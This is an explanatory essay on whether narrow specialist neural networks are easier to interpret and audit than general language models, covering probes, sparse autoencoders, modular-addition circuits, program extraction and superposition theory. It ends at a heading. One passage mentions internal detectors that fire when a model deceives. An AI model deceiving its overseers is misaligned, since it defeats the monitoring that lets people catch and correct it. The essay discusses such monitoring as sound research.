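# Are specialist AI models easier to interpret and audit than general ones?

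## What is being compared, and how researchers look inside a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that an automated training process adjusts step by step. A specialist model is a network built for a single bounded domain, such as chess, protein sequences or the labelling of photographs. A general model learns from very broad data and handles many kinds of task; in practice it is a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. With either kind, the engineers who trained the network can look at every weight and still be unable to say why it produced a given output. Interpretation means working out that reason from what the network represents and computes internally.

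Some proposals for safer AI call for specialists instead of ever more general systems, and their advocates count easier inspection among the benefits. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, write that narrow systems may be easier to understand mechanistically and to verify. They do not test this, since their experiments concern how to make a narrow network. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, doubt that generality is desirable at all, and auditability is one of their concerns. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of a long essay against building AI that surpasses people across the board, proposes composite systems whose workings humans can monitor and understand. Some of the components may be black boxes, so people would mainly understand how the parts fit together, and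 perhaps not the inside of any one network.

If specialist models are easier to inspect, a regulator has a reason to prefer them even where a general model performs better. Otherwise, any argument for them has to depend on something else, such as the limited range of things they can do.

### What "narrow" can mean

People who call a model narrow may mean that its training data come from one domain, that its users can ask it for only one task, or that the network itself is small. Models often have some of these properties without the others. A narrow domain does not limit how skilled a model can be. A chess engine has a narrow domain and task, and it plays better than any human. *Keep The Future Human* gives AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as its example of a capable but narrow system.

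A network with a narrow task can also be large. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. By that definition, a language model that only offers next-word prediction is a specialist, though they point out that it may still contain trillions of parameters. The definition suits customers and lawmakers, who deal with the system from outside, but is of little help to someone trying to understand how the network works internally.

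A model with a narrow task may also have been trained on broad data. According to Michaud and colleagues, most domain-specific models today are general models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further on examples from one field. A programming assistant made this way may only write code, while its weights still hold much of what the original model learned about Roman history and home cooking. Broad training may sometimes be necessary. On an artificial puzzle, the same researchers found that networks learned a composite skill far more readily when the training data also included its simpler parts. They warn that the puzzle is contrived, and that developers in many fields train good models on data from that field alone.

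*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists several ways to make a system narrow. Developers can train it on a limited dataset for one task, or distil it from a larger generalist model by training it to imitate that model's outputs. They can also restrict its actions, so that a driving system can only drive. Restricting actions may make a system safer, but it doesn't change the weights, so it cannot make the network easier to interpret.

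Driving is also hard to classify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* places self-driving cars among the narrow systems outside its scope. The task is narrow, but the camera images vary widely because almost anything can turn up on a road.

This affects how widely a result applies. If researchers manage to interpret an eight-layer network trained only on chess games, their success could be due to its narrow domain or to its being much smaller than a frontier language model.

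### Interpreting a network and auditing it

"Understanding" a network can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. With a network that plays chess, a researcher might want to establish only that it represents a fact such as "there is a knight on the square f3" somewhere inside, which amounts to finding a meaningful feature. It is harder to explain one behaviour, such as why the network moves that knight to e5 in a particular position. The explanation has to show how the facts represented inside the network lead to the move. Explaining the whole network would mean accounting for every part of it, in every position it could be given.

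Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) make a similar division in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories. They argue that monitoring a model for one kind of behaviour may take only a partial understanding, whereas a mathematical guarantee would require an understanding that holds across the entire range of inputs. They also describe an ambition that some researchers call enumerative safety, which is to list all of a network's components and confirm that none relates to, say, bioweapons. For this purpose, the completeness of the list matters more than the depth of each description, because a dangerous component could be among those that nobody has found.

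An auditor, working separately from the developer's training process, checks a model for specified flaws or unwanted behaviour and may never look inside it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) argues for auditing narrow tools in this way, using policing as its example. Whether two photographs show the same face has a right answer, so an auditor can count a program's errors, compare the rates between ethnic groups and judge whether they are tolerable without reading the model's weights. An analyst can also explain predictions without looking inside, by varying the inputs and noting which of them change the result. The paper argues that this method does not work for general-purpose models, because they write open-ended text, for which there is no agreed standard of correctness. It is a preprint that reports no new measurements, and it concedes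 that narrow tools have a poor record in criminal justice.

So a specialist could be easy to audit and hard to interpret. Interpretation can still help an audit when testing isn't enough. An auditor can play ten thousand games against a chess engine and still miss the rare type of position in which it blunders, and examining its internals might suggest where to look. Sharkey and colleagues think that internal checks can be useful well before anyone fully understands a model. A detector that fires when a model deceives would still help to catch deception, even if it also fires when the model only recognises it.

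### Neurons, activations and features

A network processes its input in layers, each containing many neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations change with the input. The activations at one point in the network form a list of numbers, or vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

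In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a small language model trained only on written records of chess games. It has eight layers and represents each stage of a game as a list of 512 numbers. The records list the moves ("1. e4 e5 2. Nf3") but never show the board, so if the network represents where the knight stands, it must have learned to compute that from the moves.

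Often no single neuron represents a fact such as a knight being on f3. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Researchers therefore usually look for a feature as a direction among the activations. On this view, the vector for a position is roughly a sum of arrows, one for each fact about the position, and a longer arrow means a more strongly represented fact. Sharkey and colleagues consider it well supported that some concepts are directions. The stronger claim that all concepts are directions has failed for some models.

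### Linear probes

To look for the knight with a linear probe, a researcher runs thousands of games through the network and records the activation vector x at a chosen layer for each position. They label each position yes or no for "knight on f3" by checking the actual board. They then fit a simple classifier that computes w·x + c (each activation times its own coefficient, summed, plus a constant) and outputs yes when the result is positive. If the classifier is accurate on new games, the concept can be read from that layer, and the coefficients w give a direction for it.

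A probe can find only what the researcher thought to label. If the network sorts chess positions by features that players have no name for, a search for familiar concepts will miss them. A probe that seems to detect the knight may instead be detecting something that usually accompanies it, such as the text "Nf3" earlier in the record, which stays there after the knight has moved on. Testing the probe on games where the knight has since left that square would expose the mistake. Such tests would not show that the network uses the information to choose a move, because a probe measures correlation, and a network can carry information that does not affect its output.

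### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder works the other way round, without a list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the form that Karvonen and colleagues give:

x ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ + b

Here x is the activation vector, each d is a dictionary direction of length one, b is a constant vector, and each f(x) is a nonnegative number that sets how strongly its direction is present. The dictionary usually has more directions than x has dimensions, but for any one position nearly all of the f values should be zero. In our example, the few nonzero values might include one for the knight on f3 and one for a pinned bishop.

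Training balances two demands. Writing x̂ for the right-hand side of the equation, the process minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖ + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the real activation and its rewritten version. The second is a penalty on active entries, weighted by λ, which the researcher sets. Raising λ makes the lists of active entries shorter and easier to read but leaves more out, while a low λ gives an accurate copy with so many entries that it is hardly easier to read than the original. The directions must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the f values and lengthening the directions to compensate. Even with fixed lengths, the penalty pushes active values below the level that would reconstruct x best, and later designs try to correct for this.

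The entries come without labels, so a researcher has to look at the inputs that activate an entry most and guess what they share. Sharkey and colleagues note that this procedure yields plausible explanations even for randomly chosen directions. Chess makes the guesses easier to check, because researchers can count how often an entry is active when there is a knight on f3. They still choose which facts to check, though, and Karvonen and colleagues say their scores are sensitive to the preconceptions behind that choice.

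A more basic problem is that the dictionary misses part of x. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation, according to the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Some of the missing part follows a predictable pattern, so researchers cannot assume it is noise. The dictionary may also lack a concept that the network has, because the entries depend on the text or games used to train the autoencoder. Enlarging the dictionary reduces the error but takes more and more computation, and at the extreme every input would have its own entry, which would explain nothing.

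A sparse autoencoder shows what is present at one point in a network, but not how it got there. To study that, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same sparse design but is trained to predict the activations leaving a layer from those entering it, so that it can stand in for the layer. For example, one entry might respond to "knight on f3" and write "this knight can go to e5" into the output. Like the autoencoder, a transcoder has reconstruction error, and it could also arrive at the right output by steps that the original layer does not take.

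### Interventions and circuits

To find out whether the network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and watch the output. If d is the direction for "knight on f3", they can remove that component from the activation x by replacing x with x − (x·d)d, then run the remaining layers. If the network then stops proposing moves by that knight, the direction had a causal role. They can also patch the activation, replacing it with one from another run, for example on an otherwise identical position with the knight still on its starting square, g1.

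Patching can locate only information that differs between the two runs. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a researcher patches activations from "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and sees the answer move from Paris towards Rome. This locates the information about the country, but not the information that the answer should be a city, because both prompts share that. An intervention can also push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and its odd behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Each test requires a new run of the model, so testing every component of a large network takes a lot of computation, and the faster methods are approximations.

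A circuit is a set of connected features or units that carry out an identifiable step of computation, such as the path from "knight on f3" and "e5 is free" to a preference for moving the knight to e5. To find one, researchers choose a task, divide the network into parts, use interventions to discard the parts that do not matter, and then work out what each remaining part does. They judge the circuit by whether it reproduces the full network's behaviour, whether it contains anything unnecessary and whether it leaves out anything important. A circuit can match the network's behaviour well on average and still be a poor guide to what it does on any single input, a flaw that Sharkey and colleagues find in published examples. They add that researchers have mostly picked tasks that are simple to define, and that attempts on arbitrary behaviours have gone less well.

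## The case that a narrow domain makes a network easier to understand

Michaud and colleagues suggest in passing that narrow systems may "be easier to understand mechanistically." They cite a review by Bereska and Gavves and the one by Sharkey and colleagues, but both survey interpretability research in general and don't compare narrow networks with broad ones. Michaud and colleagues come closer to an argument in their discussion. A network's computation across everything it can do may be very complex, but they hope that its computation on any one task will reduce to something simpler, such as a circuit, a short program or a much smaller network.

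Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues for narrow systems without relying on the claim that their networks are easier to understand. He proposed that AI should develop as a collection of bounded services instead of a single general agent, and Michaud and colleagues cite him on the benefits of such "tool AI". But he holds that deep-learning methods "are opaque and may remain so", and his remedy is to control the information and resources that cross a system's boundaries. He also thinks that broad knowledge of the world can help with a bounded task such as translation. A translation service with that knowledge would have a narrow task, but its network would be about as crowded as a general model's.

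### The argument in steps

A network trained only on chess games gains nothing from representing French grammar or the causes of inflation, so a researcher should have fewer features to find. Many of those features already have names, because players have spent centuries describing pins, forks and passed pawns, just as biologists have catalogued the parts of proteins. So the researcher can often recognise a feature without inventing a description of it.

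In chess, a short program can also check whether a label is right by applying the rules to the board, which nobody can do for a concept like sarcasm. A narrow task may also need only a small network, which has fewer parts to test and takes less compute to run each time. If the domain is small enough, or follows strict enough rules, a researcher may be able to check an explanation on every possible input, or prove it, instead of relying on a sample.

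Only some of these advantages come from narrowness itself. A domain needs formal rules to have definite right answers, and arithmetic has such rules even when a general model is doing it. Network size is partly the developer's choice, and if the developer shrinks the network in proportion to the number of features, superposition could be as bad as before. A narrow domain can also be far too large to check in full, as chess is.

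### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success involves modular addition, a much smaller task than chess. The answer is the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number, called the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add modulo 113. Like today's language models, it was a transformer, a network whose layers each use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different parts of the input, then process the result with a set of neurons. Language models have many such layers, but this network had one, with 512 neurons. There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and the researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. At first the network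 memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

By then, according to Nanda and colleagues, the network was adding angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, which place it on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers sit. The network then combines the two inputs using the school formulas for adding angles:

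cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Because a full turn on the circle is 113 steps, the remainder takes care of itself. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct remainder.

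*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example 55 + 71. The total is 126, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 113. With k = 1, each step is about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. Their cosines are −0.997 and −0.692, and their sines are 0.083 and −0.722. The formulas give 0.75 for the cosine of the sum and 0.66 for its sine, which correspond to 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13.

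One circle does not separate the candidates well, however. The answer 13 scores 1, but its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. The trained network instead uses five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 14 about −2, because the cosines reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues decomposed the vectors for the 113 numbers into waves. Only six frequencies (values of k) had notable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. They also found that a sum of five cosines, as in the formula above, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the values from the formulas did not change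 accuracy and raised the error measure used in training by only 3%.

They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the error much worse, whereas removing everything else reduced it by 70%. The parts the explanation left out were therefore mostly noise that slightly hurt performance.

The explanation also let the researchers track a change that an auditor testing only the network's outputs would have missed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network still did badly on unseen pairs, but the five frequencies were already replacing the memorised answers. However, the researchers knew which frequencies to track only after they had analysed the finished network.

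Almost everything here favoured the researchers, who could compute the output for every possible input and use concepts that mathematicians had worked out long before. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a great deal of manual effort. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the result as a "completely understandable algorithm", but points out that its mathematics is specific to modular addition.

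### Disagreement about the same small task

Other networks that learn modular addition may not work this way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers with a modulus of 59 and varied the strength of attention. With ordinary attention, they found the procedure described above, which they call the Clock. When they fixed attention to weight all inputs equally, the network appeared to use another method, the Pizza.

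A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices. The method fails when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

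The two methods predict different output scores. In the Pizza method, each candidate's score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza score is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b. For each of the main circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

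A less famous result in the same paper is worse for the argument. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of the analysis of these to future work. Their criterion for a circle was strict and they had deliberately altered the attention in many of the networks, so the figures may exaggerate the problem. But most of the networks in their sample had no worked-out explanation, even though the task has only 3,481 possible inputs. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circular arrangement "a robust empirical regularity", citing Zhong and colleagues among other studies.

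In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number between 0 and 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, the neurons at each frequency narrow the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They also found that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts.

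In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) downloaded two of the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one Clock and one Pizza. The inputs to the neurons formed the same disc in both, and both showed the dependence on the distance between a and b that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". This conflicts with part of the account by Nanda and colleagues, who thought that attention already multiplied sines and cosines together. According to the newer papers, each first-layer neuron receives only a sum of two waves, one for a and one for b, and any further combining happens through the neuron's own activation rule.

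The two papers share most of their authors, so no separate group has yet confirmed this in the work described here. If they are right, much of the evidence from 2023 still stands, because in both accounts the network uses a few frequencies and ends with the same kind of cosine scores. The accounts differ on the steps in between. An explanation can therefore pass demanding interventions and still get part of the mechanism wrong, even in a one-layer network.

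Understanding a network trained on a narrow task still depends on analysing it with the right concepts. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how the networks were analysed. Every non-zero remainder for a prime modulus is a power of some fixed number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. With a modulus of 7, for example, 2 is the remainder of 3², and 6 is the remainder of 3³, so their product has the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. Analysing the network in terms of these exponents revealed a small set of frequencies, and neurons that grouped neatly by frequency. Number theory supplied the right concept here, but a researcher studying a specialist model in a less well-understood field might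 not have one available.

### Turning networks into programs

An explanation would be more useful if it were a program that people could read and test. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, an automatic method for turning a trained network into such a program. It works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a vector forward as memory. For each task, MIPS looks for the smallest network that gets every test case right and rewrites its weights in a simpler equivalent form. It then records the memory vectors as the network runs. These often fall into tight clusters, which MIPS converts to bits or whole numbers. Finally, it records how each state leads to the next, searches for a simple formula that fits these transitions, and writes the result in Python.

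For binary addition, the memory vectors formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry. The resulting program adds each pair of digits and carries the one. The researchers used a formal verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, including those they had never tested. The proof covers the program but not the network, so anyone who wanted that guarantee would have to run the program instead.

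MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, but failed on 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. The researchers had already excluded tasks on which their networks did not reach perfect accuracy, so MIPS's success rate of about half applies only to tasks that small networks had learned perfectly.

MIPS soon failed as the tasks grew. It handled addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals with a modulus of 3 but not 4 to 8. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the list of states, so the search for a formula failed. In others, the network stored a continuous quantity, which MIPS cannot represent. The researchers describe many of the failures as near misses.

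An extracted program may still be unreadable. Before the weights were simplified, the program for adding up the last five numbers had unexplained constants, such as 198 and 483, and five variables that all depended on one another. After simplification, it just stored the last five numbers and added them.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues applied the idea to small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026). RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. They first translate the whole network into a RASP program, which grows exponentially with the number of layers because each route through the network gets its own variable. They then use interventions to remove the parts that do not affect the output, and replace the rest with standard operations where they can.

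The method often produced short, readable programs when the network could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on. Some programs found the most common symbol by counting, and others tracked whether brackets matched. The method failed on networks that could not handle longer inputs. The researchers suggest that these networks rely on tangled mechanisms that do not resemble a program. All the networks were small and trained on formal tasks, so narrowness cannot explain why the method worked on only some of them. Those networks seem to have learned a general rule.

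Huang and colleagues accept a program as faithful if it gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. That level of agreement is reasonable evidence that they have found the network's main algorithm, but an auditor looking for rare errors would also want to know about the inputs where the answers differ.

### What the argument needs for useful specialists

These experiments combine a narrow domain, a small network, a correct answer that follows from a rule, and often good algorithms that the researchers know in advance. A useful specialist may have only some of these advantages. Chess has exact rules, but no simple formula gives the best move, which is why people build neural networks to find it. The argument for specialists therefore depends on networks remaining easy to understand as they become more skilled than these toy cases.

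The toy cases themselves give some reason for doubt. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, transformers with more layers were less likely to arrange numbers in circles, even though the task was no broader. Nanda and colleagues also warn that larger models solve harder problems with more and larger circuits, so methods that rely on manual work will not scale.

In their paper on narrow AI, Michaud and colleagues describe two possibilities. A general model's abilities may come from a large collection of separate circuits, each suited to particular tasks. Developers could then keep only the circuits a specialist needs, which would leave people much less to understand. Alternatively, the abilities may come from a single unified algorithm. The researchers warn that it could then be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one. A strong specialist might also need most of that algorithm,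 in which case restricting its domain would remove many facts but leave the most difficult computation in place.

Modular addition cannot settle whether a narrow domain makes a network easier to understand, because a network that gets every sum right cannot become more skilled. Board games are a better test because their rules stay the same while players range from beginners to engines that no human can beat.

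## The case that size, capability and data matter more than breadth

A chess position is made up of simple facts, such as a white knight on f3. With twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares, there are only 768 such facts. But strong players think in combinations, and there are about 290,000 ways to pair two facts on different squares. Most pairs rarely occur, and many matter only in special cases. For example, a bishop and a pawn normally beat a lone king, unless the pawn is on the edge of the board, the bishop cannot attack the corner where the pawn would promote, and the lone king reaches that corner in time. The game is then a draw.

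On one view, a network becomes hard to interpret when it has to hold many rarely used features and many exceptions to its general rules. A single domain can contain many of both, so narrowing the domain would help only to the extent that it removed them. The theory of superposition gives the most precise version of this view.

### How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a very small network to find out when features overlap. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real network, so they made up their own data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, meaning that the feature is absent, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S is called the sparsity, and a higher S means rarer features.

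The network has to squeeze the n numbers into a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here h is the layer's activation vector, and W is a table of weights in which column Wᵢ is the arrow that represents feature i. To read feature i back, the network measures how far h points along Wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. If two arrows are at right angles, reading one picks up nothing from the other. But m dimensions can hold only m arrows at right angles to each other, so any extra arrow overlaps with at least one of them.

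Training minimises the error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, a number that the researchers choose. In a real network, an important feature is one that improves the answers a great deal. Elhage and colleagues give the example of floppy ears in a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

Storing one more feature reduces the error on that feature, but its overlap with the others adds errors to them, which the researchers call interference. Without the ReLU step, interference always outweighs the benefit of the extra feature, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. ReLU can make an extra feature worth storing because it sets any false reading below zero to zero.

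### Five features in two dimensions

In one experiment, a network had five features of differing importance to represent in a two-dimensional layer. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important as directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the least important. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

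Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if each has length 1, their overlap is cos 72°, or about 0.31. Arrows that are not neighbours are 144 degrees apart, and their overlap is cos 144°, or about −0.81. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1. Its reading is 1. Its neighbours, features 2 and 5, each have a reading of 0.31 although they are absent. Features 3 and 4 each have a reading of −0.81, which ReLU turns into zero.

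A negative b can remove the false readings of 0.31, but it also lowers the true reading, so the network lengthens its arrows to compensate. With b at −0.45 and arrows of length 1.2, feature 1 reads almost exactly 1 and all the others read zero. Weaker values still come out too low. For example, 0.5 becomes about 0.27.

The arrangement fails when certain features occur together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, then without any b each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, two or more coincide in about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is present half the time. This is why only rare features overlap.

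Elhage and colleagues also calculate what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is the arrow for feature i scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over every feature, including i. For each feature in the pentagon, this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), which is 2/5, so the five features together use exactly two dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, shows that no arrangement of five arrows of length 1 in a plane has less total squared overlap. The interference comes from fitting five features into two dimensions, and rearranging the arrows could not remove it. As a result, each of the layer's two activations responds to at least four of the five features.

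### Where breadth comes in

The outcome depends on how many features there are relative to the available dimensions, and on how rare and important those features are. The model has no variable for breadth, so the features could all come from chess or could span everything people write about.

In a larger experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave the network 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The total number of features hardly mattered as long as it was much larger than the number of dimensions, and doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored. So if chess alone supplies far more rare features than a layer can hold, adding French grammar would not crowd that layer further.

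Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the same model with up to 10,000 equally important features. Narrow layers gave some features an arrow and left others out entirely, even when all were equally common. As the researchers widened the layer, it stored more features until, at a critical width, every feature had an arrow. Their theory, which their experiments support, gives this width, up to a constant factor, as

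m* ≈ E·log(n/E)

where E is the average number of features present at once. With 10,000 features, of which 50 are present at a time, the formula gives about 265. With a million features and still 50 present at a time, it gives about 495. Doubling E to 100 while keeping 10,000 features has nearly the same effect, raising the width to about 460. A broader subject mostly increases n, which adds little. Inputs in which more is going on at once increase E, and a crowded middlegame position in chess may be a case of this.

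A network stores common features before rare ones. A specialist model too small for its domain might therefore leave out the rarest special cases, and no probe or autoencoder could then find them.

Breadth still affects the researcher's workload, because a hundred times as many features need a hundred times as many labels, even if the layer only has to double in width. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks. They suggest that a real network may behave like a noisy, compressed copy of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, making a specialist smaller could make it harder to interpret, because it would have fewer neurons to spread its features over.

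### What later theory has changed

An auditor who finds polysemantic neurons (neurons that respond to more than one feature) in a specialist model can't conclude that the network is short of dimensions. If two features are at right angles, each lined up with its own neuron, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, although the features still don't overlap. Shi and colleagues also describe work from 2024 in which several features ended up on the same neuron because of the network's random starting weights, even though there was room for each to have its own.

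Overlap does not always cause interference, either. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features by multiplying the overlap of their arrows, how often they are active together, and how strongly they are active when that happens. If they never occur together, the result is zero however much the arrows overlap. This suggests that breadth could even reduce the interference that sharing causes. French grammar and rook endgames seldom appear in the same passage, so a general model could overlap their features with little interference. Overlap would interfere more in a chess network, because many of its features describe the same board and are active together.

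Whether a feature is readable also depends on the method used to read it. Shi and colleagues consider two yes-or-no features stored as opposite directions in a single dimension. A network with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, because it fails only when they occur together. A purely linear method, such as a linear probe, can never explain more than half of the variation in either feature, however rare they are. So when a linear probe fails on a specialist model that stores many features in few dimensions, the model might still hold the information. To read any combination of k active features with one fixed linear map, a layer needs a width that grows nearly with the square of k, while methods that search for the few active features need a width roughly proportional to k.

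Computing new features takes a wider network than storing existing ones. According to the survey, the width needed to store yes-or-no features grows only with the logarithm of their number, if few are active at once. But a network also has to combine facts, such as "the knight can reach e5" and "e5 is undefended". If a network is flexible enough to compute any chosen list of such pairs, its width has to grow at least with the square root of the number of pairs. Ignoring constants, a million stored features need a width of about 20, whereas a million combinations need about 1,000. The bound does not apply to a network built for one fixed list, which might need less width. Still, a domain with few basic facts and many useful combinations can require a wide network.

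There is less evidence from trained networks. In theory, error should fall in proportion to 1/m as the width m of a crowded layer grows, and Shi and colleagues report that a 2025 comparison of language models found nearly that rate. But the comparison treated each word or word fragment as one feature and covered only the final layer, where the model chooses its next word, so it doesn't show how the middle layers store concepts.

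*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates how many features a trained network uses by measuring how evenly activity is spread over the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Shi and colleagues report that training on inputs altered to fool the network could raise this estimate if the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. The estimate fell when the task was complex or the network was small. This fits the idea that the task's complexity relative to the network's capacity is what matters, although any faults in the autoencoder also affect the estimate.

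### A small agent and a hidden rule

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a specialist with a much simpler task than chess. In the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sees a board of coloured shapes and sorts them one by one into four buckets, while a hidden rule determines which moves count. The experiment used only two possible rules, both based on shape alone. They never assigned the same shape to the same bucket, so one move revealed which rule applied.

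The agent was a transformer with six layers, each 256 numbers wide, that could look back over eight rounds. The researchers first trained it to imitate successful moves and then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The trained agent often began by playing as if one rule applied and switched to the other if the game rejected its move.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations at the points where the agent chose a move, with an added training term that encouraged the entries to predict the agent's choices. For each of eight concepts (the four shapes and the four buckets), they collected the entries that correctly indicated the concept at least 80% of the time they were active. At least one such entry was active on every decision involving a given bucket, and on 79% of those involving a given shape. Some single entries matched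 a strategy, such as one that was active when the agent opened by putting a circle in bucket 1, a guess that succeeds about half the time.

The entries fitted less well when the researchers grouped them. When any entry in a bucket's group was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51% of the time on average. The figure for shapes was 72%. Each entry was usually right by itself, but entries in the same group tended to be active in the same correct cases and add different false alarms. The researchers describe an entry numbered 8,720, so the dictionary contained more than thirty entries for every dimension of the layer. Researchers choose a dictionary's size, so this does not mean that the agent used thousands of features, but even this tiny domain did not yield a short, clean list.

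The experiment didn't vary the size of the network or the breadth of its task, so it can't show which of them made the concepts recoverable. Tan and colleagues also matched entries with labelled decisions, which is evidence of correlation. They limit their conclusion to the setting with two rules.

### Olah's conjecture about capability

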